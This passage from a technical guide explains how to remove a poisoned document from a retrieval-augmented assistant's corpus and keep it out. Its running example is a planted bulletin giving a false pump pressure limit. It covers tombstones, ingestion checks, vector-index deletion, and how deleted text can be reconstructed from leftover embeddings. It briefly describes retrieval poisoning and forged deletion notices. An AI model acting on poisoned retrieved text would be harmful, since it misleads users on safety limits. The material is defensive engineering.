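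A LangChain developer could build such a key with a custom encoder, but the key should include the hash or a version that changes with the text. With a key such as "D-1042, chunk 2", LangChain would skip the corrected text as already indexed and keep the false text.

The design doesn't find the partner's version automatically, because it has its own document number and hash, and its wording is too different for MinHash to match. An embedding search with the bulletin's text would probably return it, along with the manual page. A reviewer then has to read both, add the partner's version (D-1187) to the order and leave out the manual page (D-0310).

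### Resolving a removal request

Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026), in *Deletion Isn't Enough*, call this step resolution. Their audit method for RAG systems requires mapping each request to concrete identifiers that the system can enforce, including aliases, redirects and duplicates, and logging the whole mapping. The mapping must be deterministic, so that the same request always produces the same list. They argue that without stable identifiers and consistent rules for aliases, nobody can properly measure whether a removed record still turns up in searches.

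For a target page t, they define the set of pages to check as:

Cl(t) = {t} ∪ Redirect(t) ∪ Alias(t)

Their worked example uses Wikipedia, where an old title often redirects to the current page. They chose a dataset with stable page identifiers and note that standard question collections such as Natural Questions generally lack these identifiers. A company's shared drive is unlikely to have a list of redirects, so the factory has to build one in its registry. The formula also misses reworded copies, which have no formal link to the original.

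Tavakoli and Sanderson also allow for an identifier that marks one statement within a record, when the rest of the record may stay. This would suit a genuine manual with one altered figure. The auditor has to create these identifiers, because the method doesn't assume that systems provide them.

For the pump, the log might look like this:

| Step | What it finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Path in the request | D-1042, versions 1 and 2 | Remove version 1, keep version 2 |
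| Earlier paths in the registry | D-1042 again, under a former folder | Nothing to add |
| Exact hash of the file | D-1055, a copy in a project folder | Remove |
| MinHash | D-1090, a copy with a new letterhead | Remove |
| Embedding search | D-1187, the partner's version, and D-0310, the manual page | Remove D-1187, keep D-0310 |

The first three steps follow fixed rules, so they are easy to repeat. The last two depend on thresholds and a reviewer's judgement, so the log should also record the settings, the embedding model, the rejected candidates and the reasons for each decision. If someone later asks why the manual page is still in the corpus, the operator can show that a reviewer checked it against the plate on the pump.

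The list covers only what was in the corpus on the day of the search. If the partner reissues the text later, that copy won't be on the list, but the factory can still catch it by comparing each incoming record with the quarantined text.

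## Keeping a lasting record of each deletion (tombstones)

To keep a deleted item out of the corpus, the loader needs a tombstone, a lasting record that someone removed the item. Database designers worked out most of the rules for tombstones in the 1980s, but they assumed that a newer version of a deleted item is legitimate, which isn't safe to assume when the item was poisoned.

### Death certificates

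In *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1989), Demers, Gealy and colleagues studied the directory of Xerox's internal network. Several hundred servers translated names into machine addresses, and many of them held copies of the same entries. To keep the copies alike, each server regularly picked another at random and the two compared entries. Every entry had a timestamp, and if two copies of an entry differed, both servers kept the newer one.

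This method spreads additions and changes but not deletions, because a missing entry has no timestamp to compare. If server A deletes an entry that server B still has, the next comparison copies the entry back to A. The researchers warned that a deleted item will eventually be "resurrected" unless someone deletes every copy at once.

Their remedy is to replace the deleted item with a death certificate, which has its own timestamp and spreads like any other entry.

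| Server A | Server B | Both servers after the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Address from day 10 | Address from day 10 |
| Death certificate from day 20 | Address from day 10 | Death certificate from day 20 |
| Death certificate from day 20 | New address from day 25 | New address from day 25 |

Death certificates take up space, so the servers have to discard them at some point. They could wait until every server has confirmed receipt, but in a network of several hundred servers there is a good chance that at least one is down for hours or days. A simpler rule is to keep each certificate for a fixed time, such as 30 days, but an old copy that turns up after that brings the deleted item back. A longer period lowers this risk but takes more space.

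Demers and colleagues found a way to keep certificates for much longer in the same space. Every server keeps the certificate for a first period, τ₁. After that, only r randomly chosen servers keep a dormant copy for a further period, τ₂. If an old copy of the item reaches one of these servers, the server reactivates the certificate, which then spreads through the network again.

The length of τ₂ follows from the space available. Suppose that deletions arrive at a steady rate and that each of n servers has room for τ days of certificates. The active certificates use τ₁ days of that room. Since only r of the n servers keep each dormant certificate, the dormant ones use τ₂ × r/n days on an average server. Setting τ₁ + τ₂ × r/n equal to τ gives:

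τ₂ = (τ − τ₁) × n / r

With 300 servers, three dormant copies, space for 30 days of deletions and a first period of 15 days, τ₂ is 15 × 300 / 3, or 1,500 days. The same space can therefore hold more than four years of deletions.

A dormant copy is lost when its server fails permanently. After one server half-life, the time in which half of the servers fail permanently, a certificate that started with r dormant copies has a 2⁻ʳ chance of having lost them all. That chance is one in eight with three copies and about one in a thousand with ten, but using ten copies also shortens τ₂ to 450 days.

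The scheme can also fail as the network grows, because news of a deletion takes longer to reach every server. If it takes longer than τ₁, old copies keep reactivating dormant certificates. The extra traffic slows the news further, and Demers and colleagues expected this to end in "catastrophic failure".

Reactivation also must not delete legitimately restored items. Suppose a server holds a dormant certificate from day 100. On day 299 a user restores the item on another server, and on day 300, before the restored item has spread, an old copy from day 50 reaches the first server. If that server changed the certificate's date to day 300 to make it spread, the certificate would look newer than the restored item and delete it. Each certificate therefore has a second date, the activation timestamp, which controls only how it spreads and when servers discard it. The server sets this second date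 to day 300 and leaves the first at day 100, so the certificate cancels the copy from day 50 but not the item from day 299.

Xerox's servers all accepted death certificates, so an old certificate eventually had no copies left to cancel. The factory's partner and the factory's backups don't accept them, so the bulletin can stay in those places indefinitely, and the factory has no safe date for discarding its record of the deletion. Suppose it keeps snapshots for two years and tombstones for 30 days. If someone restores a 23-month-old snapshot taken just before the deletion, the bulletin will come back, and the tombstone that would have blocked it will have been gone for 22 months.

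### Expiry dates in current databases

Current databases make the same trade-off between saving space and preventing deleted data from returning. Cassandra is a database that keeps copies of the same data on several machines, called nodes. Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* explains that the database writes a timestamped marker for each deletion and keeps it for a grace period, ten days by default. This marker is also called a tombstone, although it sits inside the database and expires.

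In the documentation's example, three nodes hold a value A. One node fails, and a user deletes A. If the other two nodes simply erased A, the next repair would copy it back from the failed node. With markers, the repair copies the deletion to that node instead. But if the node stays down longer than the grace period, the other two may have discarded their markers, and A then returns to all three. The documentation calls such data a zombie. One setting prevents Cassandra from discarding a marker until a repair has covered the data, which is close to the older idea of waiting until every server has confirmed the deletion.

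Elasticsearch handles a late copy differently. According to Elastic's *History retention settings*, the search engine keeps recent deletions so that a copy of the index that was briefly offline can replay them. By default, it keeps them for 12 hours after the copy stops responding. A copy that comes back after that can't replay the missing deletions, so Elasticsearch replaces it with a full copy of the index. This takes longer than replaying deletions, but it doesn't bring deleted documents back.

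Neither mechanism stops a loader from writing the bulletin again. Elasticsearch has a separate mechanism for late writes, which uses version numbers. OpenStack, an open-source project for running cloud services, needed it for its search service, Searchlight. OpenStack's *ElasticSearch Deletion Journaling* explains that Searchlight rebuilds its index from other services while those services also send it change notices, which can arrive out of order. If "delete object 2" arrives before "create object 2", the index ends up with an object that no longer exists. When each operation has a version number, Elasticsearch keeps the deletion's number and rejects the late "create" because its number is lower.

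By default, Elasticsearch keeps a deleted document's version number for only 60 seconds, according to Elastic's *Index modules*. The purpose is to control operations that happen at about the same time, according to Elastic's *Delete a document*. In *How to (temporarily) stop Elasticsearch from expunging deleted documents?*, a user stored version 4 of a document, deleted it as version 6 and tried to store version 4 again. Elasticsearch returned an error, but the same command succeeded after a wait. A nightly sync usually runs hours after the deletion, too late for this check to block an old version.

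Extending the period doesn't solve the problem. In *Questions regarding index.gc_deletes*, a user who wanted to block old versions forever asked about setting the period to 100 years. ywelsch, who writes as one of the developers, replied that the node keeps these version numbers in memory, so it loses them when it restarts and would eventually run out of memory. ywelsch suggested keeping the document in the index, marking it as deleted and filtering it out of searches. The mark would survive a restart, but not a rebuild of the index from its source files.

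### Sources that announce their deletions

The factory can't send its deletions to the partner, but some publishers announce theirs to everyone who copies from them. *The Open Archives Initiative Protocol for Metadata Harvesting* (Lagoze, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2002) defines OAI-PMH, a protocol that lets services collect catalogue records from libraries and preprint archives. Each archive must declare one of three levels of support for deleted records. The last column of the table lists a possible way for a retrieval corpus to handle each level.

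| Declared level | What the archive does | How to find its deletions |
|---|---|---|
| persistent | Keeps a full history of deletions with no time limit | Request the changes since the last run |
| transient | May report deletions, but doesn't guarantee a lasting or consistent list | Request changes often, and sometimes compare full lists |
| no | Keeps no information about deletions, so records just vanish | Compare full lists |

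For a deleted record, the archive returns the identifier, the deletion date and the status "deleted", but not the record's contents. However, Op de Coul (2011), in *harvester guidelines*, notes that a service that collects only one subject set gets no notice when a record leaves that set. If the factory collected only the set "pumps" and the publisher moved a faulty record to another set, the factory would keep its copy. Santelli (2008), in *Question about deleted records*, read the protocol as letting an archive restore a deleted record under the same identifier, possibly without evidence of the deletion. A factory therefore has to keep its own history if it wants to know that a record was once withdrawn.

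Atom, a format for feeds of news and blog entries, originally had no way to announce deletions. Snell (2012), in *The Atom "deleted-entry" Element*, added a notice that must give the entry's identifier and the time of its removal. It can also name the person who removed the entry and include a comment, such as "Removed comment spam". If a feed contains both an entry and a notice for it, the reader's software compares their dates. It should treat the entry as deleted unless the entry is newer than the notice, in which case the publisher has issued the entry again and the software should ignore the notice.

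The notices are only advisory, so a program that copies the feed may ignore them. An attacker can also forge them to get genuine entries deleted. Snell advises programs to ignore a notice for an entry that has never appeared in the same feed, and to verify where the feed came from. An unsigned notice for a signed entry, or one signed with a different key, may be a forgery. By the same logic, a notice in the partner's feed should be able to withdraw the partner's own bulletin but not the manufacturer's manual page.

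### When the newer version is the false one

In all of these systems, a later version can override a deletion. On Xerox's servers, the entry with the later timestamp always won. Cassandra overwrites the marker if a client writes the item again during the grace period. Elasticsearch accepts a write with a higher version number, and Atom readers accept an entry with a later date. This rule is reasonable among honest users, because someone who writes an item after its deletion presumably wants it back.

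But anyone who can save a file can produce a later version. If the operator removes the bulletin on Monday and the attacker saves the same text on Tuesday, a system following the classical rule accepts it. This can also happen without an attacker, because a nightly export may give every file a new date even if its text hasn't changed. Dates inside the text are no more reliable, since attacks such as CorruptRAG insert claims that newer data support the false answer.

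The tombstone of a poisoned item must therefore stay in force until a person lifts it, regardless of the date on any version that arrives later. The threat-sharing platform MISP already treats deleted events this way. According to the MISP manual published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the block on a deleted event uses its UUID, an identifier that the event keeps when it moves between organisations. Administrators can also block whole organisations, tags or text patterns.

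| Block on | What it stops | How false content can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| UUID | One event, including later versions of it | Someone publishes it under a new UUID |
| Organisation | New events and updates from that organisation | Another organisation publishes it |
| Tag | Events that have the tag when they arrive | The event arrives without the tag |
| Text pattern | Event descriptions and data values that contain the pattern | Someone rewords it |

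A factory has the same choice between blocking an identity and blocking a claim. Blocking the path "bulletins/pump-limit.txt" and the partner's record 4471 is easy and precise, but it misses the same document reissued under a new number. Blocking the claim that the pump may run at 9 bar would catch the reissue too, though a simple text pattern such as "9 bar" would also keep out accurate documents that contain it.

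Quarantine is usually the safest response when an identity block matches an arriving text that has changed, or when a claim block matches any arriving text. The new text at a blocked path may be a correction, and if the loader silently dropped it, the tombstone would prevent the factory from repairing the corpus.

Ordinary withdrawals can follow a looser rule. If a publisher deletes one of its own records as a duplicate and later restores it, the factory can accept the newer version as usual. Each tombstone should therefore record whether the source withdrew the item or the factory removed it as poisoned.

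### What a tombstone contains

A tombstone has to contain enough information to recognise the item when it returns and to let a reviewer understand the decision months later. For the pump bulletin, it could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Removed texts | The bulletin and its copies, and the partner's version, each with a hash and a MinHash fingerprint |
| Blocked names | bulletins/pump-limit.txt; partner's record 4471 |
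| Blocked claim | This pump may run at 9 bar |
| Reason | Poisoned; the plate on the pump gives 6 bar |
| Decision | Names of the operator and the reviewer, and the date |
| Approved versions | Hash of the corrected bulletin |
| Quarantined copy | Its location |
| Status | Active |

Like the second date on a death certificate, the list of approved versions lets the factory readmit a legitimate item while still blocking the false one. A hash is safer than a date here because an attacker can't give the false text the same hash as the approved text.

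The tombstones belong in their own small database, which the loader can read but not change, so that someone who gains control of the loader's account can't remove a block. The factory must also keep the tombstones and the quarantined copies out of every folder that a sync reads. Otherwise the loader could index a tombstone, and the assistant would retrieve a document that says the pump may run at 9 bar.

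### The ingestion check

The loader runs this check on every document before splitting it into chunks:

```
for each arriving item:
    if the tombstone list is unavailable:
        hold the item and alert the operator
    else:
        hits = active tombstones that match its text, name or claim
        if there are no hits:                          admit it
        else if its text equals a removed text:        drop it and log this
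        else if every hit lists its text as approved:  admit it
        else:                                          quarantine it
```

The loader puts texts in a standard form before it hashes them. To look for the claim, it compares the MinHash fingerprint and the embedding of the arriving text with those of the removed texts. The loader would then treat some typical arrivals as follows:

| Arriving item | What matches | Result |
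|---|---|---|
| The bulletin with a new date on the file | Removed text | Dropped |
| The bulletin at its old path with one word changed | Name and claim | Quarantined |
| The corrected bulletin at the same path | Name and claim, but the text has approval | Admitted |
| The partner's record 4498 with new wording | Claim | Quarantined |
| A new edition of the manual page, with 6 bar | Claim, by mistake | Quarantined until a reviewer approves it |
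| A guide to replacing seals | Nothing | Admitted |

The manual page is a predictable false match, because embeddings are poor at distinguishing 6 bar from 9 bar. The loader should keep the old edition in the index while the new one waits for review, because deleting the old chunks first would leave the assistant without a source for the pressure limit.

Holding every incoming item while the list is unavailable could delay a genuine safety bulletin, but admitting everything would let deleted items back in, possibly without anyone noticing. For short outages, the factory could use a read-only copy of the list kept on the loader's machine. Only items deleted since the copy was last updated could then get back in.

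Timing can defeat the check even when the list is available. For example, the loader might check the bulletin at 02:00:00 and find no tombstone. At 02:00:05 the operator adds one and deletes the rows. At 02:00:10 the loader finishes its work and writes the rows again. Two rules prevent this:

1. The operator adds the tombstone first and deletes the rows afterwards.
2. The loader writes the rows first, then checks the list again and deletes them if a tombstone has appeared.

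If the tombstone exists by the time of the second check, the loader finds it and removes the rows. If it doesn't exist yet, the loader must already have written the rows, so the operator's later deletion removes them. This only works if the operator deletes by document identifier, because a list of chunk keys from the previous evening might not include the new rows. Each program must also be able to read the other's latest changes, which may require a short wait in systems that apply changes with a delay.

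With a managed service such as Bedrock, the factory can't add steps to the loader, but it can run the check earlier. It copies admitted files from the original bucket to a second bucket and lets the service read only the second one. When the factory removes a file from the second bucket, the next successful sync removes the file's chunks. The factory can keep the file in the original bucket as evidence.

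### Rebuilds and restored backups

An index rebuild starts from the source files and an empty index, so it discards anything stored only in the old index. This includes deletion marks, the flags that hide entries from searches, and the "deleted" label that ywelsch suggested. If the bulletin is still in one of the sources, the new index has no record of its removal. With a separate tombstone list, the loader checks the bulletin against the list during the rebuild, as it does on any other night.

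The list should hold hashes of whole documents as well as chunks, because a rebuild may use different chunk boundaries. If the rebuild uses a new embedding model, the factory has to re-embed the quarantined texts before it starts, or the claim check could miss the partner's reworded version.

Restoring a snapshot is harder to control, because it puts rows back without going through the loader. The operator therefore has to run the check on every restored document, using the current tombstone list, before users can search the index again. If the factory restores an index from 1 March with a tombstone list from the same night, a bulletin removed on 10 March will return and the check won't stop it. The factory should back up the tombstones separately from the index, and copy each new one to a second location as soon as someone adds it.

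### How the list grows

The main reason to discard death certificates was to save space, because hundreds of servers in the 1980s each had to store them. Space matters much less for a single list. If a tombstone takes about 1 kilobyte without the quarantined text, 10,000 of them take about 10 megabytes. Looking up a hash or a name also stays fast as the list grows.

Reviewers' time is a bigger constraint. Suppose 2,000 documents arrive each month and each claim block wrongly matches one document in 100,000. Reviewers would see about two wrongly flagged documents a month with 100 tombstones, and about 190 with 10,000. A busy reviewer might then approve documents without reading them.

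The factory can borrow the idea of dormancy for its claim blocks. It can keep blocking hashes and names permanently, since this takes almost no resources, and give each claim block a review date. If nothing similar has arrived for two years and no old backup contains the item, a reviewer can make the claim block dormant. If the old bulletin or its path turns up again, the loader catches it by hash or name and reactivates the claim block, in case reworded versions are arriving too. A reworded version that arrives under a new name before the claim block is reactivated would get through.

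### Wrongful blocks and who may lift them

Blocks confuse people who don't know about them. According to MISP's instructions for deleting many events at once, administrators setting up a connection may find that some events arrive and others don't, "for no apparent reason". The loader should therefore log each refusal with the tombstone's number and notify the person who submitted the document.

The same instructions recommend keeping the block if the organisation never wants to receive the event again, and removing it if the deletion was only part of a test. But the sample code turns on the setting that removes blocks. An administrator who runs it unchanged deletes both the events and their blocks, so the next synchronisation can bring the events back.

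A wrongful tombstone can do more damage than a wrongful deletion, because it also keeps out future copies. If someone falsely reports the correct limit of 6 bar as wrong and the operator blocks that claim, the loader will hold back every new edition of the manual that states it. A single operator could reasonably block one exact text, because that block affects no other text. Blocking a claim or a whole source should require a second person and evidence from outside the corpus.

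Some blocks become wrong over time. If the manufacturer fits the pump with a stronger housing and raises its limit to 9 bar, the old false claim becomes true. An announcement of the change shouldn't be enough to lift the tombstone, because it would look exactly like the planted bulletin. A reviewer would have to confirm the change with the manufacturer, using contact details that didn't come from the announcement.

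Even then, approving the new bulletin's hash is safer than lifting the whole tombstone, because factories may still have pumps with the old housing, and 9 bar is still dangerous for those. The reviewer should lift the whole tombstone only if the original decision was a mistake or the claim is now true wherever the assistant might apply it. Whoever submitted the item shouldn't take part in that decision.

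In MISP, an administrator lifts a block by deleting its entry from the blocklist. MISP can keep an audit log of changes to its data, with the old and new values, but administrators have to turn this on. For a retrieval corpus, it is simpler to change the tombstone's status to "lifted" and record who lifted it, when and why. If the same text causes trouble again, the next reviewer can see why someone readmitted it.

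### Tombstones that contain sensitive text

Some poisoned items contain text that the factory shouldn't keep, such as a false report that a named technician caused an accident. If a tombstone quotes the report, anyone who can read the list of tombstones can still read the accusation.

OAI-PMH's deletion notices avoid this by leaving out the record's contents. The comment in Snell's example gives the reason for a removal without repeating the removed text. MISP lets an administrator block an event by its UUID and leave the description and comment empty.

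A tombstone could store only the item's name and a hash of its text. An ordinary hash doesn't fully protect short texts, because someone with the list of tombstones could hash likely sentences until one matched, for example by trying one technician's name after another in the same sentence. A keyed hash, which combines the text with a secret key, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Hashes can't match a reworded accusation, though. For that, the loader needs the text, a MinHash fingerprint or an embedding, and software can sometimes recover names from embeddings. The factory has to choose between catching more rewordings and keeping less information about the technician. For the pump bulletin, keeping the full text is the obvious choice. For the accident report, a keyed hash and a blocked source name may be enough if a person reviews any new document that mentions both the technician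 and the accident. That review still requires a list with the technician's name on it, which only the few reviewers should be able to read.

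## What stays in a vector index after a delete command

The tombstone list stops the loader from adding the bulletin again, but the bulletin's embedding may still be in the index. On a delete command, many vector databases mark the entry as deleted but leave it in the HNSW graph, because removing it can make other documents impossible to find.

### How a search moves through the graph

An HNSW graph has one node for each embedding and links each node to some of its near neighbours. Its lowest layer contains every object, and each layer above it contains far fewer, according to *Vector Indexing* in the documentation of the vector database Weaviate. A search starts at an entry point in the top layer and moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, repeating this until no neighbour is closer, then continues one layer down. The upper layers let a search cross most of the corpus in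 a few steps, and the lowest layer supplies the results.

In the lowest layer, the search keeps a list of the best candidates so far and follows each one's links. The following five-chunk layer is an invented example. Each distance is from the question about the pump's maximum pressure, so a smaller number means a closer match.

| Chunk | Distance | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse rules (entry point) | 0.9 | Cleaning schedule, seal guide |
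| Cleaning schedule | 0.8 | Warehouse rules, seal guide |
| Seal guide | 0.6 | Cleaning schedule, bulletin |
| Bulletin (9 bar) | 0.2 | Seal guide, manual page |
| Manual page (6 bar) | 0.3 | Bulletin, seal guide |

From the warehouse rules, the search finds the cleaning schedule and the seal guide, and continues from the seal guide because it is closer to the question. The seal guide leads to the bulletin, and the bulletin leads to the manual page. If the system passes two chunks to the model, they will be the bulletin and the manual page.

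The manual page links to the seal guide, but the seal guide doesn't link back, because each node here has room for only two links. Each node stores the nodes it points to, but not the nodes that point to it. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty of deletion to this design. The index has to find every link to the bulletin before it can remove them all. Storing links in both directions would double this part of the index and make every update more complicated.

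### Cutting a node out

If the index simply erases the bulletin's node and its links, the seal guide leads only to the cleaning schedule, and no node leads to the manual page. The page is still in the index, with its text and embedding intact, but no search can reach it. The model receives the seal guide and the cleaning schedule, so the deletion has removed the true figure from the search results along with the false one.

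The page that contradicts a poisoned item is especially vulnerable to this, because both texts cover the same subject, so their embeddings are probably close together. Real graphs have more links, though. Weaviate's default settings allow up to 64 per node in the lowest layer, so a single deletion will rarely isolate a page.

The damage grows with the number of deletions. In *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025), researchers at Amazon and MIT took four collections of a million vectors each and deleted 80% of the vectors in small steps. They measured recall, the share of the ten true nearest neighbours that a search finds. Recall fell fastest when they removed nodes without repairing the links around them.

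### Marking the entry and filtering the results

A deletion mark avoids this damage because the node and its links stay in place. The search still passes through the bulletin to reach the manual page, and a filter then drops the bulletin from the results.

In the Amazon and MIT experiments, marking gave the best recall of all the methods, including rebuilding the index. But the index never shrank, and by the end each search needed about three times as many distance calculations as it did with the researchers' own repair method.

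Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, got a different result. After five rounds of deleting a batch of vectors and inserting new ones in a standard collection, marking vectors as deleted gave the worst search performance, and rebuilding the index gave the best.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies filter. In the Amazon and MIT version, the search never stops at a marked node. Yamashita and colleagues run an ordinary search and then remove the marked entries from its results, which can leave a short or empty list. Suppose two marked chunks of the bulletin rank first and second for the pump question, and the manual page ranks third. A system that fetches two results and then filters them passes nothing to the model. An operator should therefore find out whether the database replaces the results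 it filters out.

### Reusing the slot, repairing the links or rebuilding

hnswlib, an open-source HNSW library, can put a new entry in the slot of a marked one. This saves space and overwrites the old vector, but only once a new entry arrives. The library also chooses new links for the old node's neighbours, and in doing so it can drop the last link to some other node.

In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) deleted and reinserted a random 5% of a collection 3,000 times. Afterwards, 3% to 4% of the entries were unreachable, and recall had fallen by about 3%. Making the search more thorough didn't help, because no path led to those entries. The test was severe, equivalent to replacing the whole collection 150 times. To keep these entries findable, Xiao and colleagues put them in a small backup index and searched both indexes.

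Repairing the graph means adding links that bypass the deleted node. In the pump example, one link from the seal guide to the manual page is enough. The Amazon and MIT researchers proved that linking all of a deleted node's neighbours to one another preserves the path of any search that used to pass through the node. But a node with 32 neighbours could need 496 such links, and a graph with that many links is slow to search.

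The proof also does not cover searches where the deleted node was closer to the question than any of its neighbours. The pump question is one of these, since the bulletin is its closest match. For a planted text, these searches are likely to include the questions the attacker targeted.

Practical methods add fewer links. The one that the Amazon and MIT researchers designed ended 2 to 5 percentage points below a full rebuild in recall. The method of Wu and colleagues works in three steps:

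1. It marks the node, so that searches stop returning it, and notes which nodes it points to.
2. It runs a short search for nodes that point to the deleted one, and links the surviving neighbours to each other.
3. It raises the version number of the deleted node, which invalidates any remaining links to it.

With this method, a deletion takes nearly the same amount of work as an insertion and is up to 19 times faster than with earlier methods. Some earlier methods also preserve accuracy well. In one test by Wu and colleagues, after half of the vectors had been deleted, recall fell only from 99.6% to 98.8% with one older method and rose slightly with another.

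*When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026) found no advantage in repairing the graph only when its measured recall drops, compared with a fixed schedule that uses the same amount of repair work. The paper's first version had reported an advantage, but this came from an error in how the researchers calculated the baseline.

A rebuild creates a new graph from the remaining entries, so no old links survive, but it takes the most computation. Yamashita and colleagues propose marking entries as deleted until accuracy is about to fall below a chosen level, then rebuilding. In their test, each round replaced 100,000 of 500,000 vectors, and the target was to find the nearest neighbour among the top ten results 84% of the time. To stay near that target, the method had to alternate one round of marking with one rebuild.

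### How long a marked entry stays

Weaviate marks a deleted object with a tombstone. The object stays connected to the graph until a background cleanup reassigns its links and permanently deletes it, along with the tombstone. Weaviate's *Vector index* gives a default interval of 300 seconds between cleanups.

Cleanup takes longer on large indexes, so operators can set a minimum and a maximum number of marks per run. For 300 million objects in one part of a database, Weaviate suggests starting with a minimum of 1 million and a maximum of 10 million. With that minimum, the bulletin's five chunks would presumably stay in the graph until nearly a million other objects had also been marked as deleted.

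Qdrant, another vector database, stores entries in segments and rebuilds a segment when enough of its entries are marked as deleted. The sample configuration in Qdrant's *Optimizer* sets this threshold at more than 20% of a segment with at least 1,000 entries. The bulletin's five chunks make up 0.01% of a segment of 50,000, so they could stay for years. But a rebuild for any other reason also drops marked entries. An operator who wants them gone sooner can change the HNSW graph settings, which makes Qdrant rebuild the older segments, though this can take a long time on a large collection.

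Other products also wait for larger maintenance jobs to remove deleted data. Lucene, the search library inside Elasticsearch, marks a deleted document with a single bit and reclaims its space only when it merges segments, according to Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents*. Oracle rebuilds its HNSW index in the background once changes reach a certain percentage. In Zilliz's managed database, searches stop returning entries as soon as they expire, and the service typically erases them within 24 hours, according to the company's *Set Collection TTL*. The page doesn't extend this timing to entries that a user deletes by command.

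Disk usage doesn't reliably show whether the cleanup has happened. In *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, a user deleted some 600,000 of about 4 million vectors. The log recorded completed cleanups, but disk usage stayed the same. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate*, Weaviate doesn't free the space immediately even after it has cleared every mark.

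### Reading deleted vectors from the disk

In June 2026, Chakraborttii and colleagues published three tests, including the one in which they read deleted vectors from ChromaDB's files. In the other two, they stored 5,000 records in Weaviate and 5,000 in FAISS, an open-source library for vector search, and set out to delete 10% of each set. The evidence is much stronger for ChromaDB than for Weaviate or FAISS.

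| System | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB | The researchers read all 500 deleted vectors from the index file, nearly identical to the originals | The vectors survived the deletion |
| FAISS | The delete request failed with an error, and all 5,000 vectors remained readable | This type of index has no delete function |
| Weaviate | The files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes, in a format the researchers couldn't read | The vectors may have survived |

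ChromaDB records deletions in a separate SQLite database and leaves the index file unchanged. The researchers opened that file with hnswlib and retrieved the vector for each number they requested, including those ChromaDB had marked as deleted. For Weaviate, they relied on disk size alone, and the forum reports show that files can stay large even after a cleanup.

The researchers then tried to turn the vectors back into text with Vec2Text, a program that guesses a text, embeds the guess, and corrects it to bring its embedding closer to the target vector. The results for Wikipedia texts averaged 0.207 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap on which 1 means the same words in the same order. These were far from copies, but in the 98 biographical records, the program recovered 46% of the place names.

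Some of those details might have come from similar records that were still live. To check this, the researchers chose 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the live data. The program still recovered such details from nine of them.

Results on medical texts varied widely. From 1,000 invented patient records, the program recovered half of the surnames but no dates of birth or record numbers. On 100 real intensive-care notes, it scored about 0.005, which is close to zero. Further training on medical texts raised the score to 0.077, and a more thorough search of possible wordings raised it to 0.232 on the records that evaluation covered. Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute the poor initial result to the program, since the vectors were intact, and the improvement after training supports this explanation.

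This hardly matters for the pump bulletin, but someone who obtains the files might recover the technician's name from the false accident report, even if the assistant never retrieves that report again.

### Encrypting the vectors and discarding the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a remedy called epoch key rotation. When someone requests a deletion, the system encrypts the vectors, destroys the key and creates a new key for later entries. It also signs a record of the event that an auditor can check. Processing 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, and the reconstruction score fell to zero.

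The method works only if the key cannot be recovered. If the key is in an SQLite database, an ordinary delete command leaves it recoverable from unused parts of the file, just as deleted vectors can be recovered. The researchers recommend storing keys in special hardware or overwriting the memory that contained the key.

Anyone who copied the index before it was encrypted can still read the vectors. The paper counts such early copies against a full rebuild, so the rebuild gets the same reconstruction score as a simple deletion mark. It doesn't count them against key rotation in that comparison, although it acknowledges the weakness elsewhere, and this makes key rotation look better than it is. A rebuild would also protect against someone who gains access later, provided the operator securely erases the old files.

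Encryption also leaves the node in the graph but replaces its embedding with meaningless numbers. In the researchers' comparison, recall dropped to 90.4%, so they advise removing the encrypted vectors later and repairing the links. The method encrypts only the vector, so the chunk's text must be handled separately. For a factory that only wants correct answers about its pump, encryption would reduce search quality somewhat without any benefit.

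### Deleted items that a search still scores

*Beyond Output Filtering* (September 2026) points out that a search may still score deleted items, that is, calculate their distance to the question, even if it doesn't return them. In the five-chunk example, when the bulletin is marked as deleted, the search returns only the manual page but still scores the bulletin on the way.

The paper introduces TSD-AUDIT, a method for detecting and preventing the scoring of deleted vectors. The researchers tested FAISS with 114,516 embeddings and treated 70% of them as deleted. FAISS's counter showed the same number of distance calculations with its built-in filter as without it. The researchers then replayed 100 queries and recorded every vector each search scored. Every search scored at least one deleted vector, but none returned one.

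That outcome was almost inevitable because deleted nodes made up 70% of the graph. The test shows how the filter works, but not how often a search would touch five deleted chunks among many thousands. Someone who sees only the results can't detect the scoring, so the paper treats it as a compliance issue and not as a leak that users could exploit.

TSD-AUDIT avoids scoring deleted entries by checking whether each entry is live before calculating its distance. It checks when it chooses a starting point, when it follows a link, and again when it takes a candidate from its list, in case someone has deleted the entry since. On its own, this rule would stop the pump search at the seal guide, just as cutting the bulletin out of the index would. So TSD-AUDIT also adds links between live nodes that were connected only through deleted ones. It keeps records of sampled searches so that an outside auditor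 can confirm that they scored no deleted items.

The effect on recall depended on which vectors the researchers deleted. When they chose them at random, all the methods found about 99% of the true neighbours. When they deleted a whole region of related vectors, TSD-AUDIT did better than FAISS's own filter:

| Share of vectors deleted | Gain in recall over the FAISS filter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 percentage points |
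| 70% | 16.2 percentage points |
| 90% | 42.2 percentage points |

A full rebuild had the best recall, at least 97% in every case, but TSD-AUDIT lets the index stay in service.

### When a hidden entry can still cause wrong answers

A hidden bulletin can't reach the prompt while the filter works, but it can still influence which other documents a search finds. Chakraborttii and colleagues compared two ways of deleting 50 of 1,000 embeddings, marking them as deleted and removing them from the index, and found that 95% of the result lists differed between the two. But they placed their test queries beside the deleted vectors, where changes to the graph have the most effect, and the differences don't necessarily mean that the results were worse.

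The greater danger is that the deletion mark gets lost. An application that uses the FAISS index from the Ghost Vectors test has to keep its own list of deleted entries, because the index can't delete anything. If a colleague copies the index to another server without that list, the assistant there may answer 9 bar again. A migration script that reads vectors directly from ChromaDB's index file could write the bulletin into a new database as a live entry. This brings back the false answer only if the bulletin's text has also survived, since the model reads the text and not the vector.

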